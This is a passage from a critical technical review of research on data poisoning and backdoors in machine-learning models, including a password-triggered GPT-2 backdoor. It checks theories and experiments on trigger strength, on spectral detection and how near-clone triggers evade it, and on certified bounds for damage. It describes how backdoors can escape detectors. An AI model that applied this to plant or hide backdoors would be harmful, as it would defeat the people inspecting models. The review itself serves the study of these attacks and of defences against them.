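The exact values give average slopes on logarithmic axes of −0.66 and −0.54 for the linear model and −0.35 and −0.17 for the feature learner.

The curve at 60% is steep mainly because of the relabelling. At π = 0.36, the linear model already misclassifies 39% of source-class inputs without a trigger, so a short trigger is enough to reach 60%. Such an attack would not be stealthy, because the exact formulas put clean accuracy at about 82%, down from 93%. The theorem that poisoning leaves clean accuracy unchanged to first order in π is therefore of little use at this value of π.

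Seddik and Seddik fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the measured strengths and report slopes of "about" −1/4 and −1/2 on all four datasets. They give no decimals or standard errors, and they don't separate the 60% target from the 90% target. They also report that the measured points follow the exact curves. For the synthetic data, whose clean accuracy of 93% corresponds to S = 1.5, both reports can be true at the 60% target only if "about −1/2" includes a slope near −0.65. Agreement with the exact curves is better evidence than the fitted slopes because the curves are a stricter test.

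A cleaner test of the exponents would be easy to run, because the training points come from a random-number generator and there can be more than 10,000 of them. With a million points, π = 0.0001 still leaves 50 poisoned examples. For π between 0.0001 and 0.01, the relabelling hardly matters, so the measured slopes should come close to −1/2 and −1/4.

### What the trained models were given

Seddik and Seddik compared the theory with models trained on Gaussian surrogates, even for the image datasets. For each value of π, they solved the least-squares problem directly, measured attack success on 5,000 further artificial points and used a binary search to find the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. The class means and covariance determine the theoretical curves, so there were no free parameters.

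The paper says its experiments on real data relax only one assumption, that the data are Gaussian, but this protocol keeps that assumption. Flynn and colleagues partly fill this gap for the linear model with runs on photographs. Nothing comparable exists for the squared term, which depends more on the assumption because it responds to inputs far from the centre along one direction. Real images may have many more of those inputs than Gaussian data does.

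The feature-learning models in this comparison also don't learn a feature. The experimenters calculate the direction u from the trigger and give it to the model, so training only sets the model's weights. A real network would have to learn that direction from a few poisoned examples, with no prior information that a trigger exists. The comparison therefore confirms only what a trigger detector does once it is in place.

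Surrogates also don't limit pixel values. Seddik and Seddik place the trigger along the direction in which the data vary most, which for photographs is usually close to overall brightness. At S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, the linear model would need a shift of 13.5 standard deviations along that direction. The full range from black to white probably spans fewer than ten, so no photograph could contain such a trigger.

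One experiment, shown in the paper's opening figure, compares a network in the lazy regime, where features are frozen, with one in the rich regime, where features adapt during training. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough to reach each of the two success targets in the rich regime, on all four datasets. The figure's shaded bands show standard deviations over runs.

The caption names MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but neither it nor the text specifies whether that network was trained on the images or on their surrogates. The paper also doesn't describe the network's architecture or training settings, and it reports no slopes for it. The figure supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to plant, but it is weak evidence for the exponent of −1/4, because a slope of −0.4 with a lower starting point would also put the rich curve below the lazy one.

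### A clean-accuracy gap that the theory excludes

An appendix lists clean accuracy and attack success for three poison fractions and three trigger strengths. The rows for π = 0.01 are:

| Data | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Attack success at α = 1, 3, 5 | Clean accuracy, linear | Attack success at α = 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% | 8%, 30%, 70% | 93% | 8%, 14%, 33% |
| MNIST | 97% | 97%, 99%, 100% | 85% | 15%, 28%, 59% |
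| Fashion-MNIST | 97% | 95%, 99%, 99% | 94% | 7%, 10%, 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–72% | 53%, 97%, 99% | 66% | 33%, 28%, 42% |

In these rows, attack success is at least as high with feature learning at every strength, often by a wide margin. The exceptions in the full table are the synthetic data at α = 1, where the linear model is ahead by one point at π = 0.02 and by two at π = 0.05. Within each regime, clean accuracy barely moves as π rises to 0.05. (There is no row for π = 0, so the table can't show directly that poison leaves accuracy unchanged.)

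But on MNIST the two regimes differ by 12 points in clean accuracy, far more than the theory predicts. Without poison, the best β is exactly zero, so both regimes produce the same linear classifier with accuracy Φ(S). With 1% of one class poisoned, the accuracies should differ by a tiny fraction of a point. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the standard error on 5,000 test points is about half a point. The accuracies match only in the synthetic row.

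The success rates have the same problem. In the linear column for MNIST, 59% success at α = 5 implies a trigger 12 to 14 noise units long, depending on which of the two clean accuracies is used for S. At α = 1 the trigger would be two to three units long. The feature-learning formula then predicts a success rate of about 9% if S comes from the 97% accuracy, or about 21% if it comes from the 85% accuracy, but the rate in the table is 97%. Even in the synthetic rows, the linear results imply a T of about 1.8 and the feature-learning results a T of about 1, although the trigger is supposed to be the same in both regimes.

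The table's column headings are "rich" and "lazy", which the paper otherwise uses for the network in its opening figure. Perhaps the numbers come from that network and the description of the table is wrong, since a network that learns features could easily beat one with frozen features by 12 points on real digits. If so, the table is evidence about networks, not about the formulas. If the description is right, something else differed between the two regimes, and the comparison of attack success isn't fair. Either way, these numbers don't confirm the theory.

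In the linear CIFAR-10 results, attack success falls from 33% to 28% as the trigger strength goes from 1 to 3, then rises to 42%. In the theory, an orthogonal trigger never becomes less effective as it gets stronger. A trigger that points slightly away from the target class would produce such a dip, and the direction of greatest variance need not be orthogonal to the class difference.

### Whether training finds the detector

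Seddik and Seddik check separately whether training would choose the direction they supply. They take S = 1.5, noise equal in all directions, an orthogonal trigger and π = 0.1, and let u vary along with everything else. They look for the best direction both by minimising the loss over directions in the plane of the class difference and the trigger, and by running Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, on all the parameters at once. Both methods find the same direction.

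The learned direction's overlap with the supplied trigger, as a share of the maximum, is 0.95 for a trigger four noise units long and drops to 0.64 at sixteen units. Training optimizes for correct labels on the whole training set, not for attack success, so a compromise is unsurprising. At each strength, the learned direction's attack success rate is still within three percentage points of the best possible direction's.

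A partly aligned feature splits the trigger into two parts. The part along u drives the squared detector, with an exponent of −1/4, and the rest acts through the linear weights, with an exponent of −1/2. The detector dominates when the overlap is above roughly π^(1/4). At π = 0.1 that threshold is 0.56, so an overlap of 0.95 is well above it, but 0.64 is only just above. Seddik and Seddik describe the learned directions as far inside the region where the detector dominates, which overstates the result for the longest triggers. At π = 0.01 the threshold drops to 0.32, which should make it easier for the detector to dominate, but they report no learned direction for that fraction.

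This check is a calculation that assumes unlimited data, so it can't show whether a model would find the direction from 50 poisoned examples among 10,000. It also doesn't show how long the search takes from a random start in hundreds of dimensions, where u begins almost orthogonal to the trigger and β is close to zero. Training u on finite samples and repeating the budget curves would answer both questions, but the paper leaves that to future work.

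### The most expensive direction

In both regimes the required strength is proportional to 1/T, so the best trigger direction has the largest T. For an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with variance s², T is 1/s. A direction with 100 times the variance therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong. This agrees with Wang et al. and Flynn et al., who favour the lowest-variance direction.

The formula for T contains the inverse of Σ, so T is smallest where the data already vary most. The paper's text gets this backwards, describing T as large there and concluding that "a trigger along a direction of large within-class variance is cheaper". Both this mistake and the mismatched table appear in the second version of the paper.

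The choice of trigger direction affects how one should read the experiments, but not the theorems or the exponents, because the direction enters only through T and the alignment with the class difference. Seddik and Seddik chose the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker, but by their formula this direction requires the longest trigger. It may still appeal to an attacker who fears a statistical filter more than a visible change. For an attacker who wants the weakest possible trigger, the strengths in the experiments are a worst case.

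### Fractions and counts

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The −1/4 law makes that finding less surprising but doesn't imply it, because the theory assumes unlimited data and so includes only the fraction of examples that are poisoned, not their number.

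Suppose the training set grows 43-fold, roughly the range in that experiment, while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, so the poison fraction falls by a factor of 43. To keep the same success rate, the attacker needs a trigger 43^(1/4), or 2.6, times as strong with feature learning and 6.6 times as strong without it. The same number of poisoned examples would maintain the success rate with an unchanged trigger only if the exponent were zero.

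The mismatch is worse if the attacker can't strengthen the trigger, and a fixed phrase in a document has no obvious strength to increase. With α held constant, the last factor in both success formulas has the form π/(π + π₀), where π₀ is 2/A² for the linear model and 4/A⁴ for the feature learner. Feature learning makes π₀ smaller for any trigger longer than √2 noise units, so the attack begins to work with less poison. But the success rate then depends on π in the same way in both regimes, so the difference between the two exponents, which is the paper's main result, doesn't affect the result here. At S = 1.5, with or without feature learning, an attack's success rate falls from 90% to about 11% when π drops 43-fold, compared with a clean-model baseline of 6.7%.

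The theory could be reconciled with a constant count if larger models represented the trigger more distinctly, so that T grew 2.6-fold as the training set grew. That is possible, but in the theory T is a fixed property of the data, with no mechanism for it to grow.

Another possibility is that the squared loss is the wrong starting point. A quadratic neuron has too few parameters to fit individual examples, so poison influences it only in proportion to its share of the average loss. A large network, however, can fit rare examples almost regardless of how much other data there is. Manoj and Blum's guarantee applies to classifiers that fit every training example, and the number of poisoned examples it gives does stay constant as clean data are added.

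## Whether a working poison can be detected

The theories so far predict how well a poison works, not whether a defender can detect it. Many detection methods compute a matrix from the training data or the trained model and examine its spectrum, the set of its eigenvalues. A pattern that many poisoned examples share tends to produce one unusually large eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector may show the trigger. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) predicts that a poison can change a network's behaviour before it produces such an eigenvalue.

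### A linear model with nothing else to learn

The starting point is a result on ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared length of the weights. Flynn and Granziol (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, assume that the inputs are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction and that the labels have nothing to do with them. The trigger is then the only thing the model can learn. The attacker adds αv to a share q of the examples and flips their labels. With far more examples than input dimensions, the weight along the trigger is proportional to

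qα ÷ (1 + λ + qα²).

Flynn and colleagues later derived the same rise and fall for data with two real classes, with the peak at qα² = 1 + λ.

A linear model's weight on the trigger always shows up in the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the model's score is w·x and the loss is squared, the matrix of these derivatives is wwᵀ at every input, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w. Poison that tilts w towards the trigger therefore tilts this eigenvector too.

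Flynn and Granziol tested detection on MNIST with softmax regression, a linear classifier for ten classes. They put a small cross on 10% of the digits other than 0 and relabelled them 0. Accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% without poison, and the attack worked on 79.8% of the digits that both the poisoned and clean models otherwise got right. The cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector, and subtracting that component from the images disabled the backdoor and reduced accuracy only slightly.

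In a 110-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, by contrast, lowering the poison fraction made the trigger disappear from the spectrum well before the attack stopped working. Granziol's theory is meant to explain this delay.

### Near the top of a hill

Granziol models a very wide network as kernel ridge regression. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. With the Gaussian kernel, two inputs a distance r apart have similarity exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far each example's influence reaches.

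The poison consists of m almost identical training examples with target label 1. A triggered test input lies at distance r from them, and it is a near-clone if r is much smaller than ℓ. With n training examples, the poison raises the prediction at that input by

Δf = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) · m ÷ (nλ + m),

which grows in proportion to m at first and levels off near 1. One can picture the poison as building a smooth hill in the prediction, with its summit at the poisoned examples.

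The defender inspects the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It measures how the loss curves as the pixels change. For squared loss and label y it is

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The slope term, ∇f∇fᵀ, has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to the squared slope of the prediction. On the hill that the poison builds, this is

Λ = (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)².

A near-clone lies close to the peak, where the prediction is high but the slope is almost zero, so Λ goes to zero while the attack keeps its full effect. The poison becomes visible only when Λ exceeds the clean model's largest curvature at that input. If that curvature is 0.04/ℓ², the poison becomes visible at r = ℓ/2 once Δf reaches 0.4. At r = ℓ/10, Δf would have to reach 2, which is impossible, so no amount of poison would be visible. For a linear kernel, the factor multiplying (Δf)² does not shrink to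 zero for near-clones, and Granziol predicts no such delay before the poison becomes visible.

Granziol calls the near-clone attack "provably spectrally undetectable", but the proof covers only the slope term. The bending term, (f − y)∇²f, is largest at a peak of f, where the slope is zero. Its size is about |f − y|Δf/ℓ². With r = ℓ/10 and Δf = 1, it exceeds the slope term unless the prediction is within 0.01 of the label. To leading order, it shifts the curvature equally in all directions, so a defender could not learn from it what the trigger looks like, but might still notice the shift.

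To argue that real networks produce near-clones, Granziol appeals to neural collapse, the tendency of a network's last-layer representations to gather around one point per class late in training. In a CIFAR-10 network with a poison fraction of 1%, the average representations of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from that of the target class without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 units from it with the trigger. This is good evidence that the trigger moves images into the target's region. It doesn't establish the near-clone condition, which compares a distance with ℓ, because Granziol doesn't estimate ℓ for the network. The slope in input space also depends on how quickly the representation changes with the pixels, and that change could be very quick if a small patch moves an image's representation so far.

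### Measuring the delay

The linear experiment used least squares on MNIST, with a four-pixel square in the corner and a poison fraction of 10%. Granziol predicted the poisoned weights by fitting a model without the trigger and then adding the trigger as one extra input column. The predicted weights almost perfectly matched those of a model trained from scratch. But the formula for adding a column is an exact identity for least squares, so the match mainly shows that training had converged. As the poison fraction grew, attack success rose and clean accuracy fell, both slowly. Granziol also plots the overlap between the spectrum and the trigger for these models, but doesn't state whether the delay was absent, as the theory predicts for linear models.

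The main experiments used 110-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a white L-shaped trigger. Granziol varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 3%, as well as the strength of a defence described below, data augmentation and the length of training. The poison fraction is the share of images outside the target class that were poisoned, so on CIFAR-10 the poisoned share of the full set is nine-tenths of this fraction.

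In one version, the program decides whether to poison an image each time it loads the image. Over 90 epochs at a poison fraction of 2%, about 84% of the images outside the target class carry the trigger at least once, so the fraction understates how many images the attacker alters. This version represents an attacker with access to the training pipeline. The other version fixes the poisoned images in advance, as in ordinary data poisoning, and the attack was slightly less successful in that version.

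To measure the trigger's visibility, Granziol averaged the input Hessian over a dataset, found the top eigenvector of the average, and computed its overlap with the trigger as the squared cosine of the angle between them. The delay is the range of poison fractions over which the attack already works but this overlap is still negligible. Granziol reports a delay on both datasets and shows it as a gap between curves, but doesn't quantify it or define how much overlap counts as visible.

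The choice of overlap threshold matters because thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 could give quite different delays. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images have an average squared cosine of about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 is about thirty times that, but nobody would recognise a trigger in an eigenvector that overlaps it so little. The defender can't compute the overlap anyway, because that requires knowing the trigger.

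Flynn and Granziol ran into the same difficulty with GPT-2, a small language model they trained to answer harmful questions when given a password. They ranked the model's tokens (its words and word fragments) by their weight in the top eigenvector. The password's fragments rose from below 30,000th place into the top 100. The highest-ranked token still had about 40 times the weight of any of the password's fragments, so someone who didn't know the password would probably have missed it.

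The experiments also don't match the theorem closely. The theorem concerns squared loss at a single triggered input, whereas the experiments average the full Hessian of a different loss over many images. If 1% of those images carry the trigger, averaging alone shrinks a spike at the triggered images a hundredfold. In the pipeline version, the defender has only clean images, and the theorem doesn't cover the curvature at clean images. The delay on CIFAR therefore shows how this statistic behaves there, but it is only weak evidence that near-clones cause the delay.

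A further result complicates the idea of invisibility. On CIFAR-100 with fixed poison, the overlap with the top eigenvector fell again at higher poison fractions, although the attack still worked. Granziol suspected that the trigger had moved to another eigenvector and looked for the one with the largest overlap. The values listed for CIFAR-10 are:

| Strength of defence (κ) | Poison fraction | Largest overlap | Eigenvector |
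|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | first |
| 0 | 2% | 0.38 | second |
| 0 | 3% | 0.50 | first |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.67 | third |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.79 | second |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.94 | second |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.95 | first |

With the defence on and 1% poison, the trigger dominated the second eigenvector, so a defender who inspected only the top one would have missed it. Some of the measured invisibility therefore comes from inspecting one eigenvector instead of three.

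A trigger that a person would hardly notice can still be visible in the spectrum. Granziol found that WaNet's warping, one such trigger, left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector at a poison fraction of only 0.1%. Granziol describes the comparison between WaNet and the L-shape as anecdotal.

### A penalty on sensitivity

The proposed defence does not require detecting the poison. It adds a penalty to the training loss, κ times the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which discourages the network from reacting sharply to small changes in pixels. Granziol proves that a larger κ always makes the kernel model fit its training data less closely, and calls this an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance. But a looser fit to the training data does not always reduce accuracy on new data, so the theorem does not show that test accuracy must fall, although on CIFAR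 it did fall with every increase in κ.

These results are for a poison fraction of 2% with data augmentation. Granziol doesn't name the dataset, but the accuracies suggest CIFAR-10.

| Epochs | κ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
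| 450 | 100,000 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With 90 epochs of training, attack success was 75 points lower under the strongest penalty than under the weakest, and accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The remaining 6.6% attack success is close to the rate expected without an attack, since a clean network with 75% accuracy would assign about 3% of other images to any particular wrong class. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but also raised attack success back to 71%.

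In Granziol's view, longer training somewhat improves the trade-off between accuracy and attack success. At an attack success rate of 82%, the longer run is 1.4 points more accurate. At an accuracy of 79%, the two runs have nearly the same attack success rate, so the improvement is small at best. The backdoor returned easily, so the claim that these methods produce the first networks immune to data poisoning is too strong.

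The explanation of the defence also contains an error. Granziol shows that with the Gaussian kernel the penalty acts like a larger length scale ℓ. This makes the near-clone condition, that r is much smaller than ℓ, easier to meet, not harder as Granziol concludes. By the formula for Λ, the penalty should also make any poison that survives harder to see. But in the CIFAR-10 overlaps listed earlier, the trigger showed up more clearly with the penalty than without it at a poison fraction of 1%.

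### Spectral signatures

"Spectral" detection earlier referred to a method that uses a different matrix, made up of the network's internal representations of the training examples. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) used this method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the procedure and applies it to models of program code. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the representations of all examples with a given label and subtracts their mean. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender removes the examples furthest from the mean along that direction and retrains the model.

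The guarantee assumes that poisoned and clean examples with the same label have average representations that are far apart compared with the spread within each group. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the two averages are a distance D apart, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. The method needs this added variance to exceed σ², the largest variance the examples would have in any direction without the separation. A smaller poison therefore has to differ more from the clean data to be detected. Among 5,000 real airplanes, D must be more than 3.5σ for 500 poisoned images and more than 10σ for 50.

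On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. They cautiously described the signatures as "a certain barrier" to designing backdoors, since an undetectable attack would have to avoid leaving a signature.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon described such an attack, one of the four that Schwarzschild and colleagues later reran. The network represents the attack's poisoned images much like ordinary images of the target class. The test favoured the defence by specifying which class was poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned images and 800 clean ones. In most class pairs it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best pair almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so in most pairs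 the poisoned images looked more typical than the clean ones. This result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes a separation between poisoned and clean images that is missing here.

### A backdoor or a feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without any information about the structure of the training data, so every detector needs some assumption about that structure. Suppose 500 airplane photographs in a dataset have a small logo in the corner. An attacker may have added the logo, or the photographs may all come from one agency that marks its pictures. If the files are identical in both cases, any procedure that looks only at the files must give the same answer, and a classifier trained on them will learn the same response to the logo.

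Khaddaj and colleagues therefore replace the usual assumption that poisoned examples are outliers with the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They derive a detector with theoretical guarantees from a formal version of this assumption, and report that the detector works well in practice. Their experiments support the assumption for the attacks tested. The experiments can't confirm or refute the impossibility argument, which is a matter of logic. They also don't cover a backdoor that works but is weaker than some natural feature, such as the sky behind most airplanes.

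Benchmark runs cannot show that a backdoor is invisible to every detector, because each run tests only particular statistics. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) instead proves mathematically that an attacker who carries out the training and keeps a secret key can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. An attacker who can only corrupt training examples has much less control, and benchmark runs cannot extend the proof to that case. Granziol's runs show that the top eigenvector of the averaged input Hessian misses some working backdoors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The runs did not include tests of spectral signatures on the same networks, or of the rise in robust training error that Manoj and Blum propose as a warning, so those backdoors may have been easy to find by other means.

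## Bracketing the damage from untargeted poisoning

When an attack does little damage, either the model resists poison or the attack was poor, and testing a single attack can't distinguish the two. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) addresses this problem for untargeted poisoning, the kind without a trigger. It calculates an upper bound on the damage any attack could do for a given dataset and amount of poison. It also constructs an actual attack, so the worst possible damage lies between the damage from that attack and the upper bound.

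### One calculation for both numbers

The learner is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example and never negative, so the average hinge loss is at least as large as the error rate.

Before training, the defender filters the data. The sphere filter discards any example too far from the mean of its labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means. Write F for the set of all possible examples that pass. The attacker knows the data, the filter and the learning method, and may add εn examples from F to the n clean ones. (Because ε is relative to the clean data alone, an ε of 3% means a poison fraction q of 2.9%.)

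Write θ for the classifier's weights, L(θ) for its average loss on the clean data and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on one example. Leaving aside the usual penalty on large weights, training minimises L(θ) plus ε times the average loss on the poison. Whatever the attacker adds, that sum can't exceed

U(θ) = L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum taken over F.

Training minimizes the sum, so the trained classifier's sum is at most U(θ) for any θ. The loss on the poison can't be negative, so the trained classifier's clean loss is also at most U(θ). Every θ therefore gives a valid ceiling on the clean loss. Suppose ε is 3% and a classifier has a clean loss of 0.05 but a loss of 5 on the worst example in F. The ceiling is 0.05 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.20. Another classifier, with a clean loss of 0.08 and a worst-case loss of 2, gives a lower ceiling of 0.08 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.14, so no attack can push the error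 on the clean training data above 14%.

To find a low ceiling, the algorithm repeatedly finds the example in F with the highest loss under the current θ, then adjusts θ to reduce U. The lowest U it reaches is the ceiling, and the examples it collects are the attack. Because the loss is convex, a standard result about this kind of step-by-step learning guarantees that, with enough steps, even the best classifier for the clean data plus the collected poison has a training loss close to the ceiling.

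That training loss includes the loss on the poisoned examples, so the damage to clean data can be lower than the ceiling. If the poisoned examples have an average loss of 2 after training and ε is 3%, they add 0.06 to the total.

### What a narrow gap adds

An attack that raises the error from 1% to 4% proves that 4% is possible. If the ceiling is 5%, even the best attack could do little more damage, but a ceiling of 40% leaves open whether a much stronger attack exists. An experiment could also contradict the ceiling, unlike backdoor bounds that exceed 1 at small poison fractions. An attack that obeyed the filter but did more damage than the ceiling allows would show that at least one assumption is wrong.

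There is good evidence that published attacks are often not the best possible. Suya, Zhang and colleagues prove in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) that, under mild conditions, the best attack never gets weaker when the attacker can add more poison. On Enron, a collection of e-mails labelled as spam or not, several existing attacks did less damage with more poison, so those attacks can't have been optimal.

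The floor can also rise considerably. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, Steinhardt and colleagues' attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. Suya and colleagues cite a later attack on filtered data that reached about 31%. The two attacks may not have faced the same filter, but 23% was probably too low an estimate of the worst case.

### From training loss to test error

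The derivation bounds the loss on clean training examples, but a user cares about errors on new ones. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close. They also assume that outliers among the clean data have little influence on the model, since the filter discards them along with the poison. They call the ceiling approximate because it depends on these two assumptions. If a defender estimates the class means from poisoned data, the attacker can also shift those means, and therefore the filter, towards the poison.

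The assumption about test error can fail badly. Suya and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on Dogfish, a small set of dog and fish pictures described by many features, using attacks designed with access to the test data. With 3% poison, the test error was 31.8% but the training error was only 6.5%. With 0.1% poison, they were 9.5% and 0.8%. A ceiling on the training loss does not prevent such a test error. Suya and colleagues concluded that the attacks had overfitted to the test images, so for their main results they counted errors on both training and test data, which gave 8.7%.

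### Four datasets, with and without a filter

Steinhardt and colleagues report that their attack often nearly matches the upper bound on the damage. They found that with a simple filter, Dogfish and MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7) were resistant to poisoning, but IMDB was not.

Suya and colleagues later measured how much the sphere and slab filters reduce the damage to a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss) on three of the datasets.

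| Dataset | Poison (ε) | Error increase without filter (points) | Error increase with filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Dogfish | 3% | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Enron | 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 |

(For Dogfish without a filter, one table gives the increase in error as 8.7, but elsewhere that figure is the total error.) The filters help a lot on the digits but very little on the e-mails. These figures are lower bounds on the damage, so a better attack could raise any of them.

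Without a filter, the gap between floor and ceiling is wide. With 3% poison, the best attack reached 3.6% on MNIST-1-7, where the ceiling is 20.1%, and 8.7% on Dogfish, where the ceiling is 34.9%. The two ranges overlap, so they don't establish that Dogfish is more vulnerable than MNIST-1-7, although the attack results suggest it. The ceiling applies to a different quantity than the 31.8% error on Dogfish test images alone, so the closeness of those two numbers doesn't mean the bound is tight.

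Suya and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from using the hinge loss in place of the error rate. This is plausible. If poison shrinks the weights until every clean example has a score of 0.8 on the correct side, the average hinge loss is 0.2, so the ceiling is at least 20% even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

A gap can have other causes too. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) compares an upper bound with a greedy attack that adds one point at a time, and the gap between them is sometimes relatively large. Part of the gap arises because the greedy attack isn't optimal. The rest arises because the bound simplifies the problem by letting the attacker add the same point repeatedly and by reversing the order in which the attacker and learner choose. For Steinhardt and colleagues' convex problem,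 reversing that order doesn't loosen the bound as long as the attacker can divide the poison among examples in any proportion.

### Which datasets resist

Suya and colleagues tried to explain why the same attacks ruin one dataset and barely affect another. They first solved a simple case exactly. Each example is a single number, the values in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the classifier is a threshold. The attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u with either label.

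The best attack puts all the poison at the two extremes with the wrong labels. This usually shifts the threshold a little, but if the extremes are far enough out, the loss on the poison becomes so large that training reverses the classifier, which then misclassifies almost everything it used to get right.

According to their formulas, 3% poison moves the threshold by about one unit and raises the error from 0.6% to 1.2% when the class means are −5 and 5 and σ is 2. If the attacker can place points about 200 units from the centre, the same amount of poison reverses the classifier and raises the error to 99.4%. On artificial data of this kind, the best existing attacks did about as well as the optimal one, so the lower and upper bounds on the damage are close.

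For real data, they project everything onto the weight vector of the clean classifier and measure three quantities. Sep is the distance between the projected class means, SD is the projected spread within a class, and Size is the width of the range in which the attacker can place poison. Their theory implies that datasets with high Sep/SD and Sep/Size should resist poisoning. The link with Size follows from Steinhardt and colleagues' ceiling, since a narrower range limits the loss on the worst poisoned example.

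They then ran four leading attacks, including the one by Steinhardt and colleagues, on seven datasets with 3% poison and no filter. The task in Adult is to predict income from census records. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of e-mails closest to the classifier's boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Largest error increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
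| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios predict the broad ranking of the datasets. The three with the highest ratios had the smallest error increases, and the two versions of Enron, with by far the lowest ratios, had the largest. The rank correlation with the error increase, calculated from this table, is −0.81 for Sep/SD and −0.85 for Sep/Size. The ratios are less reliable for the finer order, where Adult should be the most robust but comes third, and Sep/SD reverses Dogfish and MNIST 4–9. The seven datasets are also not all independent, since three are pairs of digits and two are versions of Enron.

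The ratios in the table use only test examples that the clean classifier gets right. With all test examples included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's 1.15, and the ratio no longer explains why Adult resists poisoning. Suya and colleagues argue that the restriction makes sense because only examples classified correctly before poisoning can become new errors. Their one-dimensional formulas support this. When σ is raised to 5 in the earlier example, poisoning increases the error only from 15.9% to 16.0%, so overlapping classes have a high error after poisoning but not a large increase. Still, Adult is the only one of the seven where the restriction matters much, so it is hard to count Adult as a successful prediction.

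### Changing one property

Changing a single property of one dataset is a better test than comparing datasets. For MNIST 1–7, Suya and colleagues let the attacker use pixel values beyond the normal range of 0 to 1, which changes only Size and leaves the clean data and the clean classifier as they were. As the upper limit rose from 1 to 2, 5 and 10, the error increase grew from 2.4 points to 3.6, 7.8 and 15.6. Images with such pixel values can't exist, but the steady rise is strong evidence that Size matters independently of the dataset's other properties.

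They could not isolate Sep/SD in the same way. Replacing digits far from the boundary with copies of digits near it lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the damage to 8.1 points, but it also cut Sep/Size by almost half.

The filter experiment gives some idea of how the two ratios combine. Filtering raised Sep/Size to 0.11 on Enron and 0.12 on Dogfish, and left Sep/SD unchanged on both. The attacks still did about six times as much damage on Enron as on Dogfish, presumably because Enron's classes overlap much more. A filter that only narrows the attacker's range can do little to reduce that overlap.

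Better features might reduce the damage from poisoning. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate ships from trucks, using features from networks at different stages of training on CIFAR-10. Networks trained for longer gave higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios and less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. When the networks were trained without images of ships or trucks, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

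### Neural networks

The argument for the ceiling holds only if training finds the lowest possible loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The algorithm also has to find the worst example in F at every step, which is easy for a linear score but usually not for a network.

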